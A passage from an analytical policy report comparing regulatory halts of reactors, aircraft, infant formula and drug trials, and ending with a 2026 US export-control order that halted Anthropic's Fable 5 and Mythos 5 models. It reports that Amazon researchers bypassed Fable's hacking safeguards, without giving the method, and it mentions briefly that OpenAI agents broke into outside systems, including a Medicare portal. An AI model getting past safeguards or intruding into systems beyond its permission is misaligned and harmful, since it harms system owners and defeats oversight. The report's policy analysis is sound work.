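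NRC inspectors at the owner's other plants have instructions to watch for equipment becoming less reliable, because the company may be diverting money to the reactor that is shut.

### Four reactor restarts

Peach Bottom's owner had to replace senior managers and retrain its operators. Unit 2 restarted in spring 1989, about two years after the order, and Unit 3 followed at the end of that year. GAO reviewed the case and, as its report's title indicates, found the NRC's restart actions reasonable but concluded that the agency needed criteria for them. The NRC had a written restart procedure by the time Davis-Besse shut down in 2002.

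At Millstone, the NRC could not rely on the company's account of its own corrections. The company first compared each reactor with its licence documents and fixed the discrepancies. Under the Independent Corrective Action Verification Program, NRC-approved outside engineers then examined a sample of safety systems in depth. They were testing the quality of the company's review, so their findings also gave evidence about the systems they did not examine. If the company had left serious errors in a fifth of its systems, a random sample of four would include at least one of them about 59 percent of the time, and a sample of ten about 89 percent. Unit 3 restarted in July 1998 and Unit 2 in May 1999, while the owner closed Unit 1 permanently.

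Davis-Besse needed a new reactor head, which FirstEnergy bought from an unfinished plant in Michigan. During the shutdown, engineers also found that debris could disable emergency cooling pumps, a fault unrelated to the nozzles or the acid. FirstEnergy had to modify the pumps and convince the NRC that its managers no longer put production ahead of safety. The NRC allowed the restart in March 2004 but required yearly outside assessments for five years.

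Three Mile Island Unit 1 was down for refuelling when Unit 2 melted down in March 1979. The NRC ordered Unit 1 to stay shut until public hearings had examined the plant and the company's fitness to run it. In 1981 the agency learned that operators had cheated in licensing examinations, which reopened part of the hearings. The same year, the company discovered that many steam generator tubes had corroded while the reactor was idle, so the shutdown had helped create a new obstacle to restarting. In 1984 the company that had operated Unit 2 pleaded guilty to a criminal charge over leak tests there. The commissioners approved the restart of Unit 1 in May 1985, and it started that October after opponents failed to stop it in court.

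### Why halts outlast their first cause

| Halt | Time until return | Main condition for return |
|---|---|---|
| A320 family, 2025 | Hours to days for most aircraft | Install sound software |
| 737-9, 2024 | 19 days | Inspect each door plug |
| DC-10, 1979 | 37 days | Pass pylon inspections |
| Elevidys trial, 2018 | 2 months | Resolve the FDA's objections |
| Maine Yankee, 1979 | 72 days | Recalculate pipe stresses |
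| Magrolimab trials | 3 months | Resolve the FDA's objections |
| 787, 2013 | About 100 days | Enclose the battery |
| MD-11, 2025 | 6 months | Replace a structural part |
| Bluebird bio's sickle cell trial | 1 year | Resolve the FDA's objections |
| 737 MAX, 2019 | 20 months in the United States | Redesign MCAS and retrain pilots |
| Davis-Besse, 2002 | 25 months | Replace the head, fix the pumps and reform management |
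| Peach Bottom, 1987 | About 25 and 32 months | Replace managers and retrain operators |
| Millstone Units 2 and 3, 1996 | About 39 and 27 months | Pass independent checks of design and management |
| Three Mile Island Unit 1, 1979 | Over 6 years | Show that the plant and the company were fit to operate |

San Onofre and Hamaoka never restarted. The quickest returns followed a simple repair or inspection, and the slowest involved doubts about the company as well as its equipment. Regulators may have reserved the longest reviews for the worst cases, so the table cannot show how much time the reviews themselves added.

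Close inspection of a halted product tends to reveal more faults. EASA's review of the MAX found that damage to one bundle of wires could also make the stabiliser move without a command, a risk that the original certification should have eliminated. If each full inspection has a 50 percent chance of finding a fault serious enough to require another inspection, the owner will need two inspections on average. If more thorough inspections raise that chance to 80 percent, the average rises to five.

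Regaining a regulator's trust also takes time. A company can replace a pipe in a week, but the regulator needs months to see whether workers report problems and managers respond. Regulators can lose trust in each other too. Before the 737 Max crashes, EASA had been doing less and less of its own work on aircraft that the FAA had approved. Its director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that EASA would now act more independently, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021).

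EASA set its own conditions for the MAX and cleared it on 27 January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. The two agencies required the same changes to the aircraft but weighed the distraction of the stick shaker differently. This device rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and a faulty sensor can set it off for the rest of a flight. EASA's simulator sessions had shown that the existing procedure overloaded crews, and it lets pilots silence the shaker by pulling a circuit breaker. The FAA tried this in 42 simulator tests and found that pilots could not reach the breaker with their belts properly fastened. One had to leave the seat, and pulling the wrong breaker could create hidden hazards.

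China took much longer. Yicai Global's *China Southern Airlines Flies Boeing 737 Max After Four-Year Hiatus* reports that the country's regulator issued instructions for modifying the MAX in December 2021. The first domestic passenger flight didn't follow until January 2023, 46 months after the grounding. Weak demand during the pandemic probably caused some of that delay.

### Fixing a known defect or showing general fitness

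A regulator can require the owner to fix the defect that caused the halt, or to show that the whole product and the company are fit to operate. Maine Yankee's owner had a definite list of pipes to check, so it knew when it had finished. Three Mile Island's owner had no such list, and each new revelation about its staff was relevant to whether it was fit to run a reactor. The NRC now has a separate procedure for long shutdowns unrelated to poor performance.

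The argument for a general review is that the first defect found may be a symptom of a wider problem. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) concluded that the flaws in how Boeing developed MCAS "were not an isolated case". A review limited to MCAS might have missed the problems with the aircraft's wiring. Similarly, the problems with Davis-Besse's pumps would have been missed if the review had covered only the nozzles.

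However, enough experts will find faults in almost any complicated product, and similar products still in use may share them. EASA found weaknesses in the MAX's system of cockpit warnings, but the previous generation of 737s had a similar system and a long record of safe service. Keeping the MAX grounded for that reason would have been hard to justify while thousands of older 737s kept flying. EASA required Boeing to correct anything unsafe before the MAX returned to service, and agreed dates or later projects for the rest. For example, it gave Boeing 12 months to study how crews cope with the warnings. The NRC's panels make a similar distinction and must record why they let an owner postpone a repair.

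For a frontier model, fixing a known defect might mean blocking one way of getting past its safeguards, which outside testers could check within days. General fitness would be much harder to show. Boeing could test the MAX against detailed federal rules on control forces, wiring and the effects of a failure, but no US agency has comparable rules for AI models. If an order required a developer to prove that its model was safe in general, the developer would not know what evidence was enough, and officials could keep asking for more. An order to halt a model should therefore name the defect the developer must fix or the tests it must pass. A regulator that adds conditions later should have to explain why the new problem is too dangerous to fix after the model returns.

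## The costs of a halt

Much of the harm from a halt can fall on the people it is meant to protect. In 2022 an American baby formula factory closed to protect babies from infection, which helped leave parents across the country unable to find formula. Researchers have also attributed deaths in Germany and Japan to the closure of nuclear reactors, which led to more burning of fossil fuels, higher electricity prices and less heating.

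### The Sturgis formula plant

Before the closure, Abbott had about 40 percent of the US infant formula market and made about 40 percent of its US supply at one plant in Sturgis, Michigan. These figures come from *The Food and Drug Administration's Inspection and Recall Process Should Be Improved* (2024), an audit by the inspector general of HHS, the FDA's parent department. They imply that Sturgis supplied about 16 percent of the country's formula. It was also the only plant where Abbott made special formulas for babies with metabolic disorders, some of whom can eat nothing else.

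The danger was *Cronobacter*, a bacterium that survives well in dry powder and can kill young babies. The FDA had several chances to look for it sooner:

- **February 2021.** A whistleblower's complaint about the plant reached the FDA through the Labor Department. Someone covering a vacant post archived it by mistake, and the FDA found it 15 months later, after a press inquiry.
- **September 2021.** On the day a routine inspection began, the FDA received a report of a *Cronobacter* infection in a baby who had drunk Sturgis formula. The inspector had already checked the complaint records, and the agency had no adequate procedure for passing on new ones.
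- **October 2021.** The whistleblower tried again, writing to seven officials. Some staff got the complaint by email, but the agency's leaders did not see it until February, apparently because paper copies went astray in the mailroom.

The FDA planned a new inspection, then postponed it when Abbott reported a COVID-19 outbreak at the plant. Inspectors arrived on 31 January 2022, 102 days after the second complaint. They found cracked dryers, water leaks and *Cronobacter* on surfaces. The FDA's *Timeline of infant formula related activities* records that the agency recommended a recall on 15, 16 and 17 February. Abbott stopped production on 15 February and announced a recall on 17 February.

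The FDA could have ordered the recall under its separate power over infant formula that poses a risk to health. But the HHS Office of Inspector General found that the FDA lacked sufficient procedures for using this power. In 2026 the office still listed fixing this as the only one of its nine recommendations that the FDA had not dealt with.

Abbott's size also weakened the FDA's position over the restart. Califf, Yiannas and Mayne (2022) told Congress in *Formula Safety and Supply* that the FDA had lost confidence in the company's safety culture. Because the country needed the plant, the FDA chose to negotiate a consent decree instead of seeking an injunction in court. A judge approved the decree on 16 May, 88 days after the recall. The plant restarted in early June, but a storm flooded it within two weeks and production stopped again until July. In August, FDA inspectors spent 26 days there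 after Abbott found signs of *Cronobacter* in finished formula.

### The shortage

The pandemic had already strained formula supplies. By 22 May 2022, about 73 percent of formula products were out of stock, according to the data firm Datasembly (Insurance Journal, 2022). This does not mean babies were getting 73 percent less formula, because other manufacturers had increased production, and Califf and colleagues said consumers bought more formula in April than in the four weeks before the recall. Some parents were probably stocking up, which would have both raised sales and emptied shelves. Others drove from state to state looking for formula, according to Food Safety News' *IG report helps tell why the infant formula shortage ever happened* (2024).

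The other plants had to make about 19 percent more formula than before to replace the 16 percent of the country's supply that Sturgis had made. If Sturgis had made only 5 percent, they would have needed to make about 5 percent more.

The FDA left the special metabolic formulas out of the recall, but Abbott held back its stock of them for an outside review. On 29 April, ten weeks after the recall, the FDA told the public how families with no alternative could get them. It had concluded that for some babies the benefit might outweigh the risk of infection.

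Emergency imports also came late. The FDA relaxed its import rules on 16 May, and the government arranged cargo flights, the first due on 22 May. President Biden used the Defense Production Act to give formula makers priority for ingredients. The FDA had worried about the concentration of formula production since March 2020, when it asked Congress for more power over supply chains. But it didn't request national stock figures until the day of the recall. Medical Xpress (2022) reported that stock rates were back above 80 percent by September.

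That month the FDA published a review of its own response. Scott Faber of the Environmental Working Group, a campaign group, complained that the review addressed symptoms and ignored the agency's fragmented leadership. The inspector general's criticism was more specific and easier to act on. In 2021 only 19 people at the FDA worked on infant formula, five of them in the office that carried out inspections. If the FDA had inspected the plant in spring 2021, Abbott might have been able to repair the dryers in stages and build up stock first.

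### Did the plant make babies ill?

The FDA counted four babies who had fallen ill with *Cronobacter* after drinking formula from the Sturgis plant, and two of them died. It has never established that the formula caused the infections. Investigators had bacterial samples from only two of the babies, and neither matched any of the five strains they found there.

The lack of a match is fairly weak evidence that the plant was safe. A plant with five known strains may have others, and tests of finished powder often miss low levels of contamination. Abbott's records showed that it had destroyed two contaminated batches, in 2019 and 2020. The inspector general also criticised the FDA for instructing staff, after the recall, to collect unopened products that had not been recalled. This could have kept them from testing the formula that sick babies had drunk.

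The number of cases was also suspicious. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention usually hears of two to four *Cronobacter* cases a year nationwide. If there were four cases a year and Sturgis fed 16 percent of formula-fed babies, the plant would be connected with a case by chance about once every 19 months. It was connected with four in about four months. But most states did not require doctors to report *Cronobacter*, so officials may have heard of more cases because they were looking for them. The FDA recorded 148 of its 167 complaints about the plant on or after the day of the recall.

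The FDA had good reason to want the plant closed for repairs, even without proof that its formula had made the four babies ill. The agency's mistake was not having a plan by then to replace the formula.

### What replaced German nuclear power

Germany's three-month reactor shutdown in 2011, which a court later found unlawful at Biblis, became a permanent phase-out, so studies of its costs cover a much longer halt than the one first ordered. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used hourly data from power plants to estimate what would have happened if the reactors had kept running. They found that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output, at a cost to society of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. They concluded that the phase-out was worthwhile only if the risk or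 cost of a nuclear accident was far higher than the evidence suggests.

Campaigners give higher figures. WePlanet (2026), an environmental group that supports nuclear power, estimates 24,000 early deaths, or about 1,600 a year since 2011. Brussels Signal's *Former German finance minister claims nuclear phase-out has not harmed the country* (2026) cites an Anthropocene Institute estimate of 19,200 over a decade. The two estimates are probably not independent, since both sources give identical figures for the mercury, cadmium and lead released. WePlanet also assumes that coal replaced 98 percent of the lost output until 2023, whereas Jarvis and colleagues found that imports replaced some of it.

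The former finance minister in Brussels Signal's headline denies that Germany's nuclear phase-out did any harm, while the head of the International Energy Agency calls it a "historic mistake". The dispute is partly about what Germany would have built if it had kept its reactors. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The Clear Benefits of Phasing Out Nuclear Power* argues that nuclear power holds back renewable energy. If so, Germany would have built less wind and solar power since 2011 with the reactors still running, and keeping them would have displaced less coal than the critics assume. The foundation, which is close to Germany's Green party, also cites a cost of €170 billion for nuclear waste by 2100. That is a weaker argument for closing reactors early, because much of the waste already existed and early closure avoids only the waste they would have produced later.

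Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that closing every American reactor would cause 5,200 more pollution deaths in a year, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear phase-out would increase pollution deaths, says study*. That is about 55 deaths a year for each reactor, or between four and five a month.

Suppose a separate inspection had kept Davis-Besse off for an extra month and avoided the 1 in 200,000 chance of core damage that NRC staff estimated. At the average rate of deaths from replacement power, the inspection would have saved lives overall only if core damage would kill more than 900,000 people. Closing one reactor probably does less harm than average, because cleaner plants can fill a small gap. Even at a tenth of the rate, the accident would have to kill about 90,000. The calculation shows that a shutdown is not automatically the safe choice. It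 doesn't show that an inspection would have been a mistake, because the staff's estimate left out the acid that was eating through the reactor's lid.

### Deaths from using less electricity in Japan

After Fukushima, Japan gradually shut down all its reactors and had to pay for imported fuel, which raised electricity prices. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) found that people used less electricity because of the higher prices, and that more people died in cold weather as a result. If their results held across Japan, the higher prices would have caused more deaths within four years than the accident itself, for which they counted 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation.

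He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, instead blame the government's campaigns to save electricity. They compared regions with different savings targets and found that the campaigns raised deaths, especially on extremely hot days, because people used less air conditioning. Prices explained little of the reduction in electricity use. The two studies are compatible, since price could matter more in winter and public appeals in summer, but adding their totals might count some deaths twice.

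The deaths from higher prices should be weighed against the accidents that closing the other reactors might have prevented, rather than against Fukushima's death toll, because the closures could not undo that accident. The number of deaths those closures might have prevented depends on how dangerous the remaining reactors were. The comparison with Fukushima is also less useful because most of the deaths attributed to the accident came from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution.

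Some of the harm may have been avoidable even with the reactors off. The government could have subsidised heating for poorer households, or told elderly people to keep their air conditioning on and asked offices and factories to save more electricity.

### When a halt is worth its cost

The earlier rule for weighing the two errors included the harm of a halt only when the product was safe. But a shortage of infant formula harms families even if the closed plant was contaminated. A fuller rule is to halt when the expected harm of running until the facts are known exceeds the harm of stopping for the same period, including any harm from what people use instead.

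Suppose the Ropeway Office needs four weeks to test a lift's clamps. If the clamps are bad, running the lift for those weeks would do 100 units of harm on average. If the lift stops, passengers will take buses on a mountain road, and the delays and bus accidents will do 10 units of harm. The director should stop the lift if the chance of bad clamps is above 10 / 100, or 10 percent. The table shows variations on this case. All the numbers are invented.

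| Situation | Harm of running if the clamps are bad | Harm of stopping | Halt if the chance of bad clamps is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buses have room | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| One company runs most lifts and all must stop, so the buses are full | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| There is no road | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| The buses have room, but an accident could be much worse | 400 | 10 | 2.5% |
| The town keeps spare buses | 100 | 4 | 4% |
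| There is no road, but essential trips continue | 80 | 10 | 12.5% |

A regulator needs stronger evidence to halt a product when few companies make it or when it lacks substitutes, so the products people depend on most are the hardest to halt. Dominating a market therefore gives a company some protection from a halt, as it did for Abbott, without making its products any safer.

Uncertainty about how much harm an accident would do can lower the threshold. In the fourth row, the director thinks an accident is equally likely to do 100 or 700 units of harm, which averages 400. Uncertainty about the harm from stopping can raise the threshold. If stopping is equally likely to do 10 or 90 units of harm, the average is 50, and the threshold rises to 50 percent. A regulator that knows little about supplies may underestimate the harm from stopping, or fear it too much to act.

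The harm done by a halt also changes over time. Suppose the shops in the village with no road have two weeks of food. Each of the first two weeks without the lift would cause 5 units of harm, and each of the next two would cause 20. If the chance of bad clamps is 30 percent, the expected harm from running the lift is 7.5 units a week, so the director should close it for two weeks but not for four. Regulators should therefore find out as much as they can early in a halt, while it does less harm, and reconsider before stocks run out.

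### Making halts cheaper

To gain time in a shortage, formula makers could keep extra stock and rotate it before it expires, or agree in advance to make each other's special products. Companies have little reason to pay for this, since families suffer most of the harm from a shortage, but a regulator could make a backup plan a condition of approval.

A fallback version can shorten the disruption from a halt. Reverting to earlier software got most of the affected A320s flying again within hours or days. Users of a halted AI model could switch to an older one if its developer still had the computing capacity to run it. This only works if the older version doesn't have the same fault, which is a serious limitation when the new version reuses much of the old one.

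A partial halt lets the most valuable uses continue. In the last row of the table, essential trips are a fifth of the lift's traffic, but losing them would cause 40 of the 50 units of harm from a full closure. Stopping only the other trips avoids 80 units of harm if the clamps are bad, and causes 10. Stopping the essential trips too would avoid at most 20 more units and cause another 40, so it would do more harm than good even if the clamps were certainly bad. The FDA used the same reasoning for the metabolic formulas, as Califano had for phenformin. But someone has to decide which uses are essential, and every user has a reason to claim that theirs is. The FDA could leave some of these decisions to doctors, who knew which babies could safely switch.

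## Halting an AI model without a licence to suspend

No US law requires approval before training or releasing a frontier model, so no agency has an approval to withdraw. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department worked around this by telling Anthropic that it now needed an export licence for two models it had released three days earlier.

Ten days earlier, on 2 June, President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) had told officials to design a voluntary system for testing the most capable models before release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the system covered, and the government would help choose "trusted partners" to get them first. The order stated that nothing in this part authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing,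 preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute to support it.

### What existing American law offers

The 2024 memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* looked for older laws that might partly substitute for a licensing system. It found the Defense Production Act and the export control rules among the most promising, but concluded that a robust licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation. The Biden administration used the Act in 2023 to make developers report on their largest training runs. The Act mainly helps the government get things made and find out who can make them, so it is an awkward basis for stopping a release.

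The memorandum also listed the president's emergency economic powers, which Lawfare dismissed in May 2026 as a basis for compulsory vetting. Those powers do not extend to "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers that rely mainly on published safety plans, incident reports and fines. None of these laws requires developers to get the state's approval before releasing a model.

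Export controls come closest to a halt power because of an unusual instrument, the "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can tell a single company by letter that it now needs a licence for a particular export. BIS does not have to publish a draft or invite comments. It has sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia about sales to China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The letter imposes the licence requirement and halts the export at the same time, because the company does not yet have a licence when the letter arrives.

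### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

The European Union does not license AI models, but under *Article 93* the European Commission may "request" a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This resembles the FDA's power over food, which companies sell without approval but may have to recall.

The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only if its own evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk to the whole Union. The clause on withdrawal and recall requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. This condition is vaguer even though the measures are harsher, but a court would probably expect strong evidence before it accepted a recall as appropriate. The Commission can also make a developer's promises binding, much as the NRC does with a confirmatory order.

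These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. A developer that ignores a request can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, which also calls informal talks with developers the "first tool of choice". The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that on 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

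Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that by October the AI Office was investigating incidents involving both OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, but that lawyers disputed how far the Act reached. One difficulty is that recalling a model from the market does not affect an agent that its developer runs internally, such as the OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal.

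### The order of 12 June

Anthropic's Mythos models are exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In April the company gave the first of them only to selected organisations, so that they could fix their own systems before attackers found the flaws. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government approved a list of 111 further recipients, many of them abroad, and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. It also reports that Anthropic cut off one telecommunications company at the government's request, and that the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls.

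Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court. The company had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling it a "supply chain risk".

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests, including requests for help with hacking. A source close to Anthropic told Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that nobody had objected.

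| Date in 2026 (Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury secretary that his researchers have found a way past Fable's safeguards |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
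| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline worldwide |
| 26 June | The department lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the licence requirement |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. The source at the company said the 1 p.m. call gave no details of the threat. An official said the government had by then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. According to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei asked for more time and information and did not promise to withdraw it.

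Short notice is normal in an emergency. The FDA suspended the Ixchiq vaccine a day after asking its maker to stop distribution. But the FDA also gave its reasons in writing, and the Commerce Department did not. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic required a licence "until further notice" before the company provided either model to any foreign country or foreign person, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. It cited two legal provisions and explained how to apply for a licence, but did not explain why the models were dangerous. Bloomberg obtained the letter, and News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reproduces part of it.

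### Why a nationality rule stopped everyone

American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. To comply, Anthropic would therefore have had to block foreigners in the United States as well as users abroad, and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Even a check that was right 99 percent of the time would let through 10,000 of every million foreign users, and the government could treat each one's access as an unlicensed export. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everybody.

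The order also barred the company's foreign employees, including some who might have helped to fix the safeguards, from using the models. American employees could still use them, and the order did not restrict training. The order halted distribution, so it would have done little about a model that was dangerous inside the company.

Customers could still use Anthropic's older models, which stayed online. The halt still did harm, including to some of the people it was supposed to protect. Mythos users lost a tool for finding weaknesses in their own systems. A British member of parliament said that hospitals and researchers in his country had been using Fable (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Several European politicians concluded that their countries should stop depending on technology that Washington could switch off.

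### Whether using a model is an export

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are the part that most clearly counts as technology under the export rules. But people who use Fable never receive its weights. They send a request to a server and get an answer. Controlling the weights alone would have affected some of Anthropic's foreign staff but not the public's access, so the Commerce Department had to treat remote use as an export.

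BIS had long taken the opposite position in its own guidance. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it.

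The government could answer that using a model can reveal its technology. In distillation, a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument unconvincing. Under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program is not an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

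A better argument is that some answers are themselves controlled technology, because they contain information needed to build or use controlled items. Just Security argues that existing law can cover AI outputs in this way. That would support requiring a licence for dangerous answers, but the letter covered the models as a whole, including their help with cooking or tax returns.

The legal grounds were also much narrower than the order. One of the two provisions concerns the risk that military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia, will obtain an item, but Lutnick applied it to every foreigner. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the consultation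 process that the law requires for such controls. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026).

Rozenshtein considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Bullock seems more likely to be right about ordinary users, given the department's earlier opinions, but no court has ruled on the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The case could have continued after the halt ended because the Commerce Department, like the FAA in *British Caledonian*,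 still claims the power to issue another order.

### Two accounts of the bypass

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers got past Fable's safeguards and obtained some information about software vulnerabilities. They disagree about how much this mattered.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" operable. A White House official said the government had shown Amazon's findings to the NSA and considered them proof. Kessler told Congress that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. Another official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none was as capable as Mythos.

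Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known. Anthropic later tested at least eight other models, including small and old ones, and reported that each could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company, according to the Miami Herald.

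Anthropic has the better public evidence on the finding itself. Anyone with the report and access to those other models could repeat Anthropic's tests, and the government has published nothing to contradict the results. But officials had reason to worry about more than this one finding. Only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's full abilities, and outsiders had found a gap in them within two days of the release. That made it more likely that there were other gaps, perhaps larger ones.

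Anthropic answered that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable without finding a way to unlock its hacking abilities broadly, and that every model has narrow gaps. If a narrow gap were enough to justify a halt, the company said, no developer could release a frontier model. This is a strong objection to the standard the government seemed to apply, but it would be weaker if attackers were already using the gap. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China of doing so, but the publication could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter.

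The government could have settled much of this quickly by trying Amazon's requests on models already available. A weekend halt while officials ran that test would have been easy to defend with the reasoning EASA used for the 737 MAX. It is unclear from the public evidence why the halt lasted another two weeks.

The lack of written reasons also leaves room for suspicion about the government's motives. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as vindication of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Written reasons would have helped the government show that it would have treated any other company the same way.

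### The terms of return

The negotiations had stalled by 16 June. Herrera and Nolan report that officials were said to be demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think is impossible for any current model. If the government had insisted on this, Fable might never have returned.

Anthropic's eventual fix was closer to repairing a known defect. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained an extra filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think that of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the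 government needed to stop the model to improve them.

The government lifted the halt in stages. The letter of 26 June exempted listed partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. This was a sensible partial halt, since it returned the more dangerous version first to the users who needed it most. The letter of 30 June withdrew the remaining controls. It cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The published extracts from the two letters include no test that either model had to pass.

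Anthropic also made promises that went well beyond the defect. It said it would give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, report serious bypasses quickly, contribute staff and computing power to joint research, and help write a common standard for the industry. Some of this continued existing work, and neither side has said whether the rest was a condition of the models' return.

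Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, are drafting a proposed scale for the severity of a bypass, which would make a future halt easier to justify. Scores would depend on how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first criterion. A regulator would need to do its own scoring, because a developer has an interest in a low score.

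### Release by request

On the day Mythos partially returned, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. It had planned a general release, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government had requested the change. Officials cleared a broad launch on about 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The request kept GPT-5.6 from the general public for about 12 days, two thirds as long as the formal order stopped Fable, but there was no order to challenge in court.

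Companies take such requests seriously because of what happened to Anthropic. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process. An official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration before release. The administration reportedly finished its framework for these reviews in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said in mid-October that the framework was still secret, and that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to it.

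The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this a licensing system without a law behind it. It warns that a president could use secret reviews to favour one company over another, or to demand changes in what a model says about politics. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described it to Politico as an "almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reports. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the system could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals.

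Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that AI companies may become less open with the government. A developer that has seen one report lead to a worldwide shutdown in about a day may be more reluctant to share its own test results.

The administration's defenders can reasonably argue that it was right to act without waiting for Congress. Mythos's abilities were new, and no law provided a better tool. Releasing a model to selected partners first gives them time to repair their systems before attackers get it, which is why Anthropic itself had released Mythos this way. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if Anthropic had paused access to fix the gap. A voluntary pause of a few days would have harmed the company much less than the order did, though it had little reason to expect that on the afternoon of 12 June.

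Many critics accept that the government needs some power to stop a model. The Center for American Progress concedes that the June order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) objects mainly that officials acted on one company's private report, with no independent check that the public could see. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute. The dispute is therefore mostly about who decides, what evidence they need and how far their decision can be appealed.

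### The order as a halt power

| Part | What the June order had | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legal hook | An export licence requirement that the letter itself created | Doubtful for remote use |
| Trigger | An unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models | Much narrower than the order |
| Evidence standard | The department's own judgement, with no findings in the letter | Poor |
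| Instrument | A letter that took effect on receipt | Fast, but too broad |
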